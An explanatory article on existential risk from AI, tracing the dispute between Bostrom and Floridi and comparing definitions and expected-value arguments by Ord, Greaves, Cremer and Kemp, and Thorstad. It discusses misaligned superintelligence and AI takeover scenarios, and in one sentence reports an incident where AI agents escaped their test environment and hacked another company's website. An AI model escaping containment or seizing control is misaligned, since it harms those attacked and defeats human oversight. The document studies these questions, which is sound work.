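# Existential risk from AI as a reason for society to prepare, and the dispute over which harms come first

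## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is the scholar most closely tied to the idea. He thinks that a machine far more capable than people could end the human species, and that society should prepare for it before anyone builds one. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who taught at Oxford and now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, thinks this concern is mistaken and harmful. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he called true AI "utterly implausible" and the preoccupation with it "irresponsibly distracting", because people already face famine, poverty and environmental disasters.

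Other writers soon used the two men to represent two camps. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) cites a 2017 article in the Italian edition of WIRED that presents experts as divided, with Bostrom on one side and Floridi on the other.

### Three questions

Most exchanges between the camps mix three questions: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on this scale, how much such a catastrophe would matter compared with the other harms that AI does or might do, and what governments, companies and researchers should do now. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

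Nobody can settle the likelihood by counting past cases, because there are none. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, therefore uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule it out. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether such estimates are worth anything.

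How much a catastrophe matters depends on how many people it harms, how badly it harms them, and whether people not yet born should count, which is a moral choice. Someone can rank one harm above another and still take the lesser one seriously. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton also says that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently.

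Bostrom writes that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can significantly raise or lower its probability. Someone could accept that a danger is real and enormous and still see nothing useful to do about it.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do, as an episode from September 2026 shows. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that he then published a plan to keep building. Amodei had already signed a statement that sets extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The two men therefore largely agree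 about the danger and its gravity. paddo, a technology blogger, concludes that their disagreement "was never about the facts". That goes a little far, since Amodei's reply leaves room for a difference over the odds, but they plainly differ mainly over what to do.

Bostrom and Floridi disagree at an earlier step in the argument, over how likely a superintelligence is. Floridi grants that humanity would be in deep trouble if one appeared, but he denies that anyone has a reason to expect one, so he advises spending the effort elsewhere.

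### The terms

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, driving a car or writing software. Luciano Floridi objects to the word "intelligence", and in an interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil (Fontevecchia 2026, *Luciano Floridi*) he describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that the systems act and produce effects but understand nothing.

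A superintelligence would be an AI, conscious or not, that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to inner states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. The argument for existential risk does not require such states. In Häggström's version, what matters is whether a machine's cognitive abilities would let it take over the world. A chess program can already beat grandmasters whether or not it has any experience of the game.

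The idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

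The argument relies mostly on the definition, which doesn't guarantee that the process will run away. For that to happen, each improvement has to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, progress slows and levels off. Floridi raises this possibility when he points out that growth curves can flatten.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what its makers or society want. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematics problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a computer to get the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice. It pursues exactly the goal it has, and its makers failed to build in things they would never have thought to mention. Researchers call the work of preventing such a mismatch alignment,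 and it is unfinished. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in a post that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marcus (2026) reproduces the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

Expected value is the tool that many people on Bostrom's side use to compare a remote disaster with a familiar harm. To get it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

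EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 20,000 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The second has an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, four times as many. If its chance is really 1 in a million, the expected toll drops to 8,000 and the order reverses. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. It also requires a common unit of harm, which is easy to find when both hazards kill people but much harder when one of them is discrimination or fraud.

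Bareis and colleagues take up the first of these difficulties. Analysts usually calculate a risk as the size of a loss times its probability, they note, but the futures in this literature are so speculative that nobody can prove or disprove them, only judge them more or less plausible. Bostrom argues, in a passage of his 2014 book that Simeone quotes, that declining to give a probability hides the uncertainty without removing it. He has a point, since anyone who spends money on one problem and not another is acting on some estimate, stated or not. But it does not follow that a made-up number deserves much weight, especially when it is multiplied by a loss large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

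Two research communities study these concerns. AI safety centres on control: what happens once AI systems become powerful enough to rival humans, and how to keep their goals in line with human values. AI ethics deals mostly with the effects of systems already in use, including biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy, the use of other people's intellectual property, and energy consumption. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference one of emphasis, and both groups do now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But relations between them are poor. Häggström recalls a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities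 "despise each other".

People have traditionally called the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". Häggström proposes dropping these labels because many leading experts now think the critical breakthrough may come within the decade. His advice is sound, and the labels are also misleading because bias or surveillance can last a very long time.

### From 1965 to 2026

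In the first line of organism.earth's selection of quotes from his article, Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not warning against it. But he added that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom named and defined existential risks and listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he argued that the outcome of building such a machine "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", as quoted by Simeone.

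Floridi followed his 2015 essay for an American Philosophical Association newsletter with two more replies in 2016. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) told Financial Times readers that the entrepreneur Elon Musk was wrong to call AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A few months later, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi (2016) called for AI that would help against famine, poverty, war and inequality. He compared people who fear ultraintelligent machines to someone who panics about monsters in a dark room when they could turn on the light.

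For some years, mostly specialists argued about this. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two public statements the following spring brought the subject to governments' attention.

The earlier one was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). The institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, while policymakers set up new regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and ways of telling real content from synthetic. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, and the count is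 now 31,810.

The letter's questions about propaganda and the loss of jobs come just before the one readers tend to remember, about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. The research the institute cites on the risks of AI includes both Bostrom's book and a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The signatories were also a mixed group. A Verge report reposted by Joe.My.God. (2023) names both Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction two months later, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030, and he counted the pause letter among the publicity successes of the people he calls "Doomers".

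On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. In the accompanying release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing. The statement includes no probability or specific measure, which helps explain how the people building the most powerful systems could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note.

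In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement lists 134,015 signatures.

The dispute resumed on 8 September 2026, when Coxon announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger confirmed this within hours and estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon's post drew over 150 million views in two days. She attributed its reach partly to a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. She complained that Coxon named no project to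 shut down and no law to pass, leaving readers frightened and with nothing to do.

Other critics disputed the premise. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denied that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence, and Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Floridi has not changed his position either. In a November 2026 interview, which Fernandes Garcia (2026) presents in Portuguese in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação*, he describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as a sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

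## What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives what is probably the most cited definition of existential risk. A risk is existential if it could cause the "premature" extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or if it could permanently destroy most of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. The second condition makes the concept wider than what most people imagine when they hear of an AI apocalypse, which is everyone dying. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the chance of one.

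Bostrom specifies "premature" extinction because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. If people have achieved a good part of what they could by then, he calls the result an existential success. He chose the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" to include more than our species. He defines "intelligent" as able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself, so descendants who had evolved into another species would still count, and machines might too.

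### Scope and severity

Bostrom judges the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its severity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Scope ranges from personal to local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Harm is imperceptible if people barely notice it, endurable if it does significant damage without ruining their lives, and crushing if it kills them or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. A car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. The AI examples in the grid below are not Bostrom's.

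| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A music app picks a dull song | A cloned voice tricks someone out of their savings | A driverless car kills a pedestrian |
| Local | A navigation app adds a minute to a town's commute | Hiring software turns away qualified applicants from one ethnic group | An army uses AI targeting to commit genocide |
| Global | Spam gets slightly harder to spot | Automated fraud disrupts banking worldwide | An AI-designed virus kills half of humanity, and the rest rebuild |
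| Trans-generational | A chatbot's misspelling becomes standard for a century | Several generations learn from AI tutors with a political slant | An AI-run tyranny lasts three hundred years and then falls |
| Pan-generational | A data centre wipes out one species of beetle | Fakes permanently corrupt part of the historical record | A misaligned AI kills everyone |

Only the bottom right cell is existential. Bostrom treats it separately because such an event would destroy the future as well as the present, and far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

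Global catastrophic risk is a broader category. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković use the term loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, in a passage quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Cremer and Kemp, who then worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study such risks, write in their critique *Democratising Risk* (2021) that others set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population. Strictly speaking, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic one, but the separate name is useful for disasters from which humanity could recover, like the virus in the grid. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years among these "endurable" global risks, and added that endurable did not mean acceptable.

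### Four classes of catastrophe

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity, which he defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses permanently or repeatedly, or levels off. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot be corrected. In subsequent ruination, humanity makes a good start after reaching maturity but later loses its prospects permanently, perhaps in an encounter with hostile aliens. Bostrom sees no practical need to worry about subsequent ruination yet, since all people can do about it now is avoid the other three.

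In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone under extinction, which he described as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life. But in his example, the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it keeps running, such life has arguably not ended. His 2013 paper puts a very similar case, in which machines without consciousness replace people, under flawed realization. That future is wealthy and capable but arguably has nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

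A permanent dictatorship built on AI could count as stagnation if the rulers freeze technology, or as a flawed realization if they develop it fully but most people live in misery. Bostrom suggests that surveillance of everyone, together with chemical manipulation of the brain, might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. He also sees this danger in safety measures, because a world authority able to monitor the entire population could become the dictatorship.

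A permanent worldwide ban on AI would be stagnation if it held. A technologically mature civilization, as Bostrom describes it, could quickly and easily build sentient, superintelligent minds if it chose to. A ban might therefore be compatible with maturity if people could lift it whenever they liked, but not if it stopped anyone from ever regaining that ability. A pause need not be stagnation. The moratorium on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 includes conditions for ending it, and Bostrom writes that even a delay of several million years would be "brief" on the scale he has in mind.

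### Is a future without new technology a catastrophe?

Bostrom told a podcast interviewer that doing without advanced AI forever would be tragic, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*.

Cremer and Kemp object that, under Bostrom's classification, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without any major new technology, just as it would be if they went extinct in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. In their view, the definition rests on three uncommon beliefs: that it is good for humans to become something more than human (transhumanism), that the best world is the one with the most total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people today (a strong form of longtermism).

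Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these beliefs are uncommon is weak. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the public thinks of a billion quiet years, and Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys. They grant that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry that a small group's values could determine which risks everybody has to guard against.

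Bostrom answers, without relying on utilitarianism, that people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open and make sure a wiser humanity has the power to act on what it learns. This is a good reason to oppose an irrevocable ban, but a weaker reason to call a contented plateau a catastrophe, since the people living on it could keep learning about what matters.

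The problem comes from how Bostrom defined the classes. His general definition refers to *desirable* development, so someone who finds the plateau desirable could deny that it is a catastrophe. But he defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, as he acknowledges, so a plateau qualifies however good life on it is. He adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be welcome if it prevented a worse one. A supporter of a permanent ban could therefore accept the label and reply that stagnation is better than extinction.

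### Lost potential and lost expected value

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning technological maturity. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the cases by which outcome becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form. The destruction need not be total, but very little of the potential can remain, he says in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes. He leaves the exact threshold vague. He agrees with Bostrom that an irrevocable end to technological progress would count, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what life could have offered.

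Ord deliberately doesn't specify what humanity's potential consists of. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then decide together which future to aim for, in a process he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without first knowing what it is. They concede that some outcomes, extinction above all, are bad on almost anyone's view. Dystopias are harder to identify, because people must settle some of their values before they can say which futures are dystopian.

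In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, surveys the possible definitions. Greaves starts with extinction and finds it too narrow. In a case from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, nobody can escape it, and after thousands of years a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the volcano, even though the regime did most of the damage long before.

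Another option is to define an existential catastrophe by its actual outcome, as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. People living through a takeover could then never be sure it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. A seemingly harmless act, such as helping a stranger across the road, would also count if it set off an unforeseeable chain of events that ended in permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this implication odd but not fatal to the definition.

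She prefers to go by what people could expect beforehand. Simplified a little, her test for an event C is:

EV(now) − EV(if C happens) > α × [EV(now) − EV(if humanity ends now)]

EV is the expected value of the future, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, immediate and painless extinction has a value of 0, and α is 90%. An AI-backed dictatorship then takes over. Life under it is worth nothing, but people have a 1% chance of overthrowing it and getting the whole future back. The expected value drops from 100 to 1. This loss of 99 exceeds the threshold of 90 (90% of 100), so the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

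The same example is also a problem for definitions based on potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has hardly reduced it, since people might yet escape. If it means how well things would go provided humanity acted as well as it could, the dictatorship again doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, because such regimes are dangerous precisely when people don't act well. The remaining reading is that potential means expected value, and Greaves concludes that it would be clearer to say so.

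Greaves also has to explain how an event changes expected value. Imagine a dictatorship whose inner circle alone knows that its AI has made it impossible to overthrow. Everyone else still hopes for a revolution. If they learned the secret, they would rightly lower their estimate of the future's value almost to nothing, so a definition based only on how evidence changes that estimate would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. She therefore asks what the discovery would cause, without treating it as evidence about the past, a method philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Discovering that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it so, and the discovery is therefore not an existential catastrophe.

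Her preferred definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", with the probabilities set by the available evidence. This is more exact than Bostrom's or Ord's wording but no easier to apply, because people with different values will calculate the expected value differently.

### Three hard cases

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He believed that most people think the opposite.

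A war that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million survivors. Under Bostrom's definition, the war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one if they rebuild. If they never do, it is existential because it causes permanent stagnation. If Greaves's test sets α, the threshold for lost expected value, at 90% and a failed recovery is worth nothing, the war is existential only if the survivors have less than a 10% chance of rebuilding. Bostrom told UnHerd that many collapses might not be existential, since civilizations have risen and fallen before, but those cases are weak evidence about a collapse on this scale. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody understands society well enough to tell which collapses would be existential, and note that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead.

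Suppose instead that AI systems kill every human being and then flourish for millions of years, with lives at least as good as ours. This is an existential catastrophe if the definition is about *Homo sapiens*, but not necessarily under Bostrom's or Greaves's definition. Greaves says that replacing our species is no catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors are intelligent and can feel. She adds that even a takeover by machines that cannot feel might not be one, if they later created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Her formula still counts the eight billion deaths as a loss, but they are a small share of the total if the future is big enough.

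Many people who understand the formula will still find that hard to accept. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the survival of the existing species. Researchers can at least ask its members what future they want. Machine consciousness also matters in this case, although it doesn't matter in the argument about danger. On Bostrom's view, the value of what follows a takeover may depend on whether the machines feel anything.

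Bostrom's definition requires the harm to be permanent, so an AI-run tyranny that tortured and killed people for a century and then ended would not be an existential catastrophe. Under his definition, even a billion contented years without advanced technology would be one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe by expected value, so the tyranny's takeover would qualify if the regime looked almost unshakeable at the time. The later escape would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

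Greaves gives a more extreme case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They outnumber everybody expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction. She requires the loss to be permanent partly to exclude such cases, because she thinks they are unrealistic and distract from the ones that worry people. This is a practical reason for excluding them, and it doesn't show that the century of torment would be less bad than extinction.

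### What the definition does to priorities

These distinctions matter more when existential risk takes priority over other concerns. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* cites Bostrom's earlier claim that, for certain utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Anyone who follows that advice would focus almost entirely on harms that meet the definition, even barely, and give very little attention to those that narrowly miss it.

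A definition limited to extinction leaves out a permanent AI dictatorship, which many people would fear nearly as much. The wider definitions include it, along with replacement by machines that feel nothing. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also include a permanent end to technological progress, so someone could use the same concept to argue against a ban on AI and against reckless development. The choice of definition also affects what a probability estimate means. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media keep reporting this as the chance of extinction.

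All these definitions exclude biased hiring software and voice-cloning fraud. They also exclude an AI-designed virus that kills half of humanity, if humanity later recovers. Ord treats such disasters as "risk factors" that can make an existential catastrophe more likely, and he thinks preventing them is worth some spending. An existential catastrophe can also be gradual, so smaller harms might build up to one if the damage became permanent.

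Bostrom worries that new research money would go to global catastrophes that carry little existential risk. In a footnote, he raises the idea of keeping total public concern roughly constant, so that as people worry more about existential risk, they worry less about a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand. He suggests this might keep fear of catastrophe from contributing to oppressive security measures, but it would still mean caring less about deaths that are certain to happen.

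Cremer and Kemp would have scientists study extinction and global catastrophe without first agreeing on the ideal future, which philosophers could debate separately. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who defend the wider concept, also recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what people mean.

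## Bostrom's two arguments about what is at stake

In the 2013 paper that defines existential risk, Bostrom also argues that preventing an existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else. He takes an impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as those who already exist, and his argument favours great caution. In a 2026 working paper, he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. That argument often favours building superintelligence fairly soon, even at a considerable risk of killing everyone.

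### The impersonal argument

Bostrom makes the 2013 argument in prose and admits that he has simplified the ethics. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A human life usually has significant positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
2. The value of a life doesn't depend on when the person lives, or on whether that person already exists or might be born later.
3. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
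4. It follows that an existential catastrophe would cost vastly more, in expected value, than any other kind of disaster.
5. People who want to do good should compare their options by expected value, even when the probabilities are very small.
6. People alive now can lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, at least slightly.
7. Anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humanity should therefore treat lowering that probability as a dominant consideration.

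Bostrom turns the conclusion into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral ends too. He wants it to keep people from wasting a limited supply of altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The rule is cruder than maximizing expected value, because it doesn't count improvements to a future that is already OK.

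Maxipok sounds like maximin, an older rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, but the two can lead to opposite choices. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. In Bostrom's example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, so following maximin means doing whatever goes best if extinction is coming anyway. Bostrom concludes that, under maximin, everyone should start partying. Suppose a costly safety programme would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Someone following maxipok would accept the programme because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 80% to 90%, while someone following maximin would reject it because in the worst case everyone dies and the money is gone too.

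The argument is part of the basis for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. Longtermists don't have to accept maxipok, and some may prefer to improve the centuries humanity will probably survive to see.

### The arithmetic

Bostrom starts with an estimate he considers conservative. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so lowering existential risk by that amount is worth

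10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

which is a hundred million.

The numbers grow if people leave Earth. Bostrom puts the biological human life that the reachable universe could support at 10³⁴ years or more. If future minds run mostly on computers, he gets at least 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. His second example gives this last figure only a 1% chance of being right and lowers the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

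0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom describes the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ and understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The slip doesn't hurt the argument, since either number is far larger than the eight billion people now alive, but it shows that the conclusion depends very little on the exact inputs.

Bostrom infers from these figures that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving those billion people would almost certainly matter more for its side effect of raising or lowering existential risk than for the lives themselves. On this view, the value of a vaccine depends mainly on whether a world with more survivors is slightly more or less likely to last, which nobody knows how to determine.

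### Do people who may never exist count?

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the second step, that a possible life has the same value as an actual one, because they think never being born harms nobody. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the 10¹⁶ future lives would not count. Bostrom's risk reduction of one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million, and an ordinary health programme could easily save more.

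Larger reductions still matter a great deal on this view. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 80 million existing lives. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that research could bring it down to 9%, can justify spending a lot on that research without counting future generations. Counting them is necessary only to justify putting tiny reductions ahead of everything else.

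Bostrom replies that many other moral views also condemn existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project, including the search for knowledge and the hope of a more just society, to which people owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and that most of the world's population would probably support prevention if they thought it over. These are good reasons to want humanity to continue, but they don't justify multiplying by 10¹⁶ possible future lives, and Bostrom concedes that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories. In a footnote he cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

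The dispute has practical consequences for AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses people who treat AI differently from housing, medicine or even war because they believe it could end humanity, and who give such risks extraordinary moral weight. It traces that position to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. Without this extra weight, AI would be judged by its harms and benefits like any other technology, though those harms might still include the deaths of eight billion people.

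### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Other critics accept that future people count but reject the use of expected value when the probabilities are minute. Philosophers call the problem fanaticism: a tiny chance of an astronomical gain outweighs any ordinary good. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or fund a project that lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰. Using the figures from Bostrom's second example, the project's expected value is 10²⁴ times as high. A project that lowered the risk by a thousandth as much would still have a far higher expected value than saving the million people. Yet nobody could check whether either project had lowered the risk by such a small amount or raised it.

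Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that very small chances raise important unresolved issues for theories of this kind, but he leaves them aside. Häggström is himself worried about extinction from AI, but he objected to using the claim about one millionth of a percentage point to guide policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls writing in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally.

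Longtermists reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. That addresses the chance that a huge future is there to save, but not the chance that a particular donation or law makes the difference. For AI, the second chance may not be tiny either. A single donor's effect could be minute while a government's is a percentage point or more, and the objection to relying on tiny probabilities is much weaker at that scale.

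### Thorstad on high risk and low reward

Thorstad's own objection accepts that future people count and that expected value is the right measure. People who urge action on existential risk usually say that the risk is high, but Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that higher risk often makes prevention less valuable rather than more, because a species that faces high risk century after century probably has little future to protect.

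He begins with a simple model from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1% per century, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives f × v, and the risk has cancelled out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the starting point is 20% or 2%:

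| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 50v |
| Gain from halving this century's risk | 0.10 × 5v = 0.5v | 0.01 × 50v = 0.5v |
| Gain from cutting it by one percentage point | 0.01 × 5v = 0.05v | 0.01 × 50v = 0.5v |

In the last row, the same reduction is worth ten times less in the more dangerous world.

The billion people in Bostrom's first example make v equal to a billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 billion, or 50 lives, instead of a hundred million. Bostrom could answer that he meant a reduction in the total risk over the whole future, which would make his multiplication correct. But it would then be much harder to believe that people can achieve such a reduction. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting ten million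 centuries is practically zero, and nobody can raise it by 10⁻⁸ just by making this century safer.

Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports Thorstad's argument that prevention is worth more if the long-run risk is low. "Optimism" in the title means believing that this risk is low, not having a cheerful attitude.

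Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the astronomical numbers. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, a 10% relative cut in a 20% risk is worth only half of the present century. Even cutting the risk by 10% in every century forever is worth only five-ninths of a century. The exception is an idea he calls the time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

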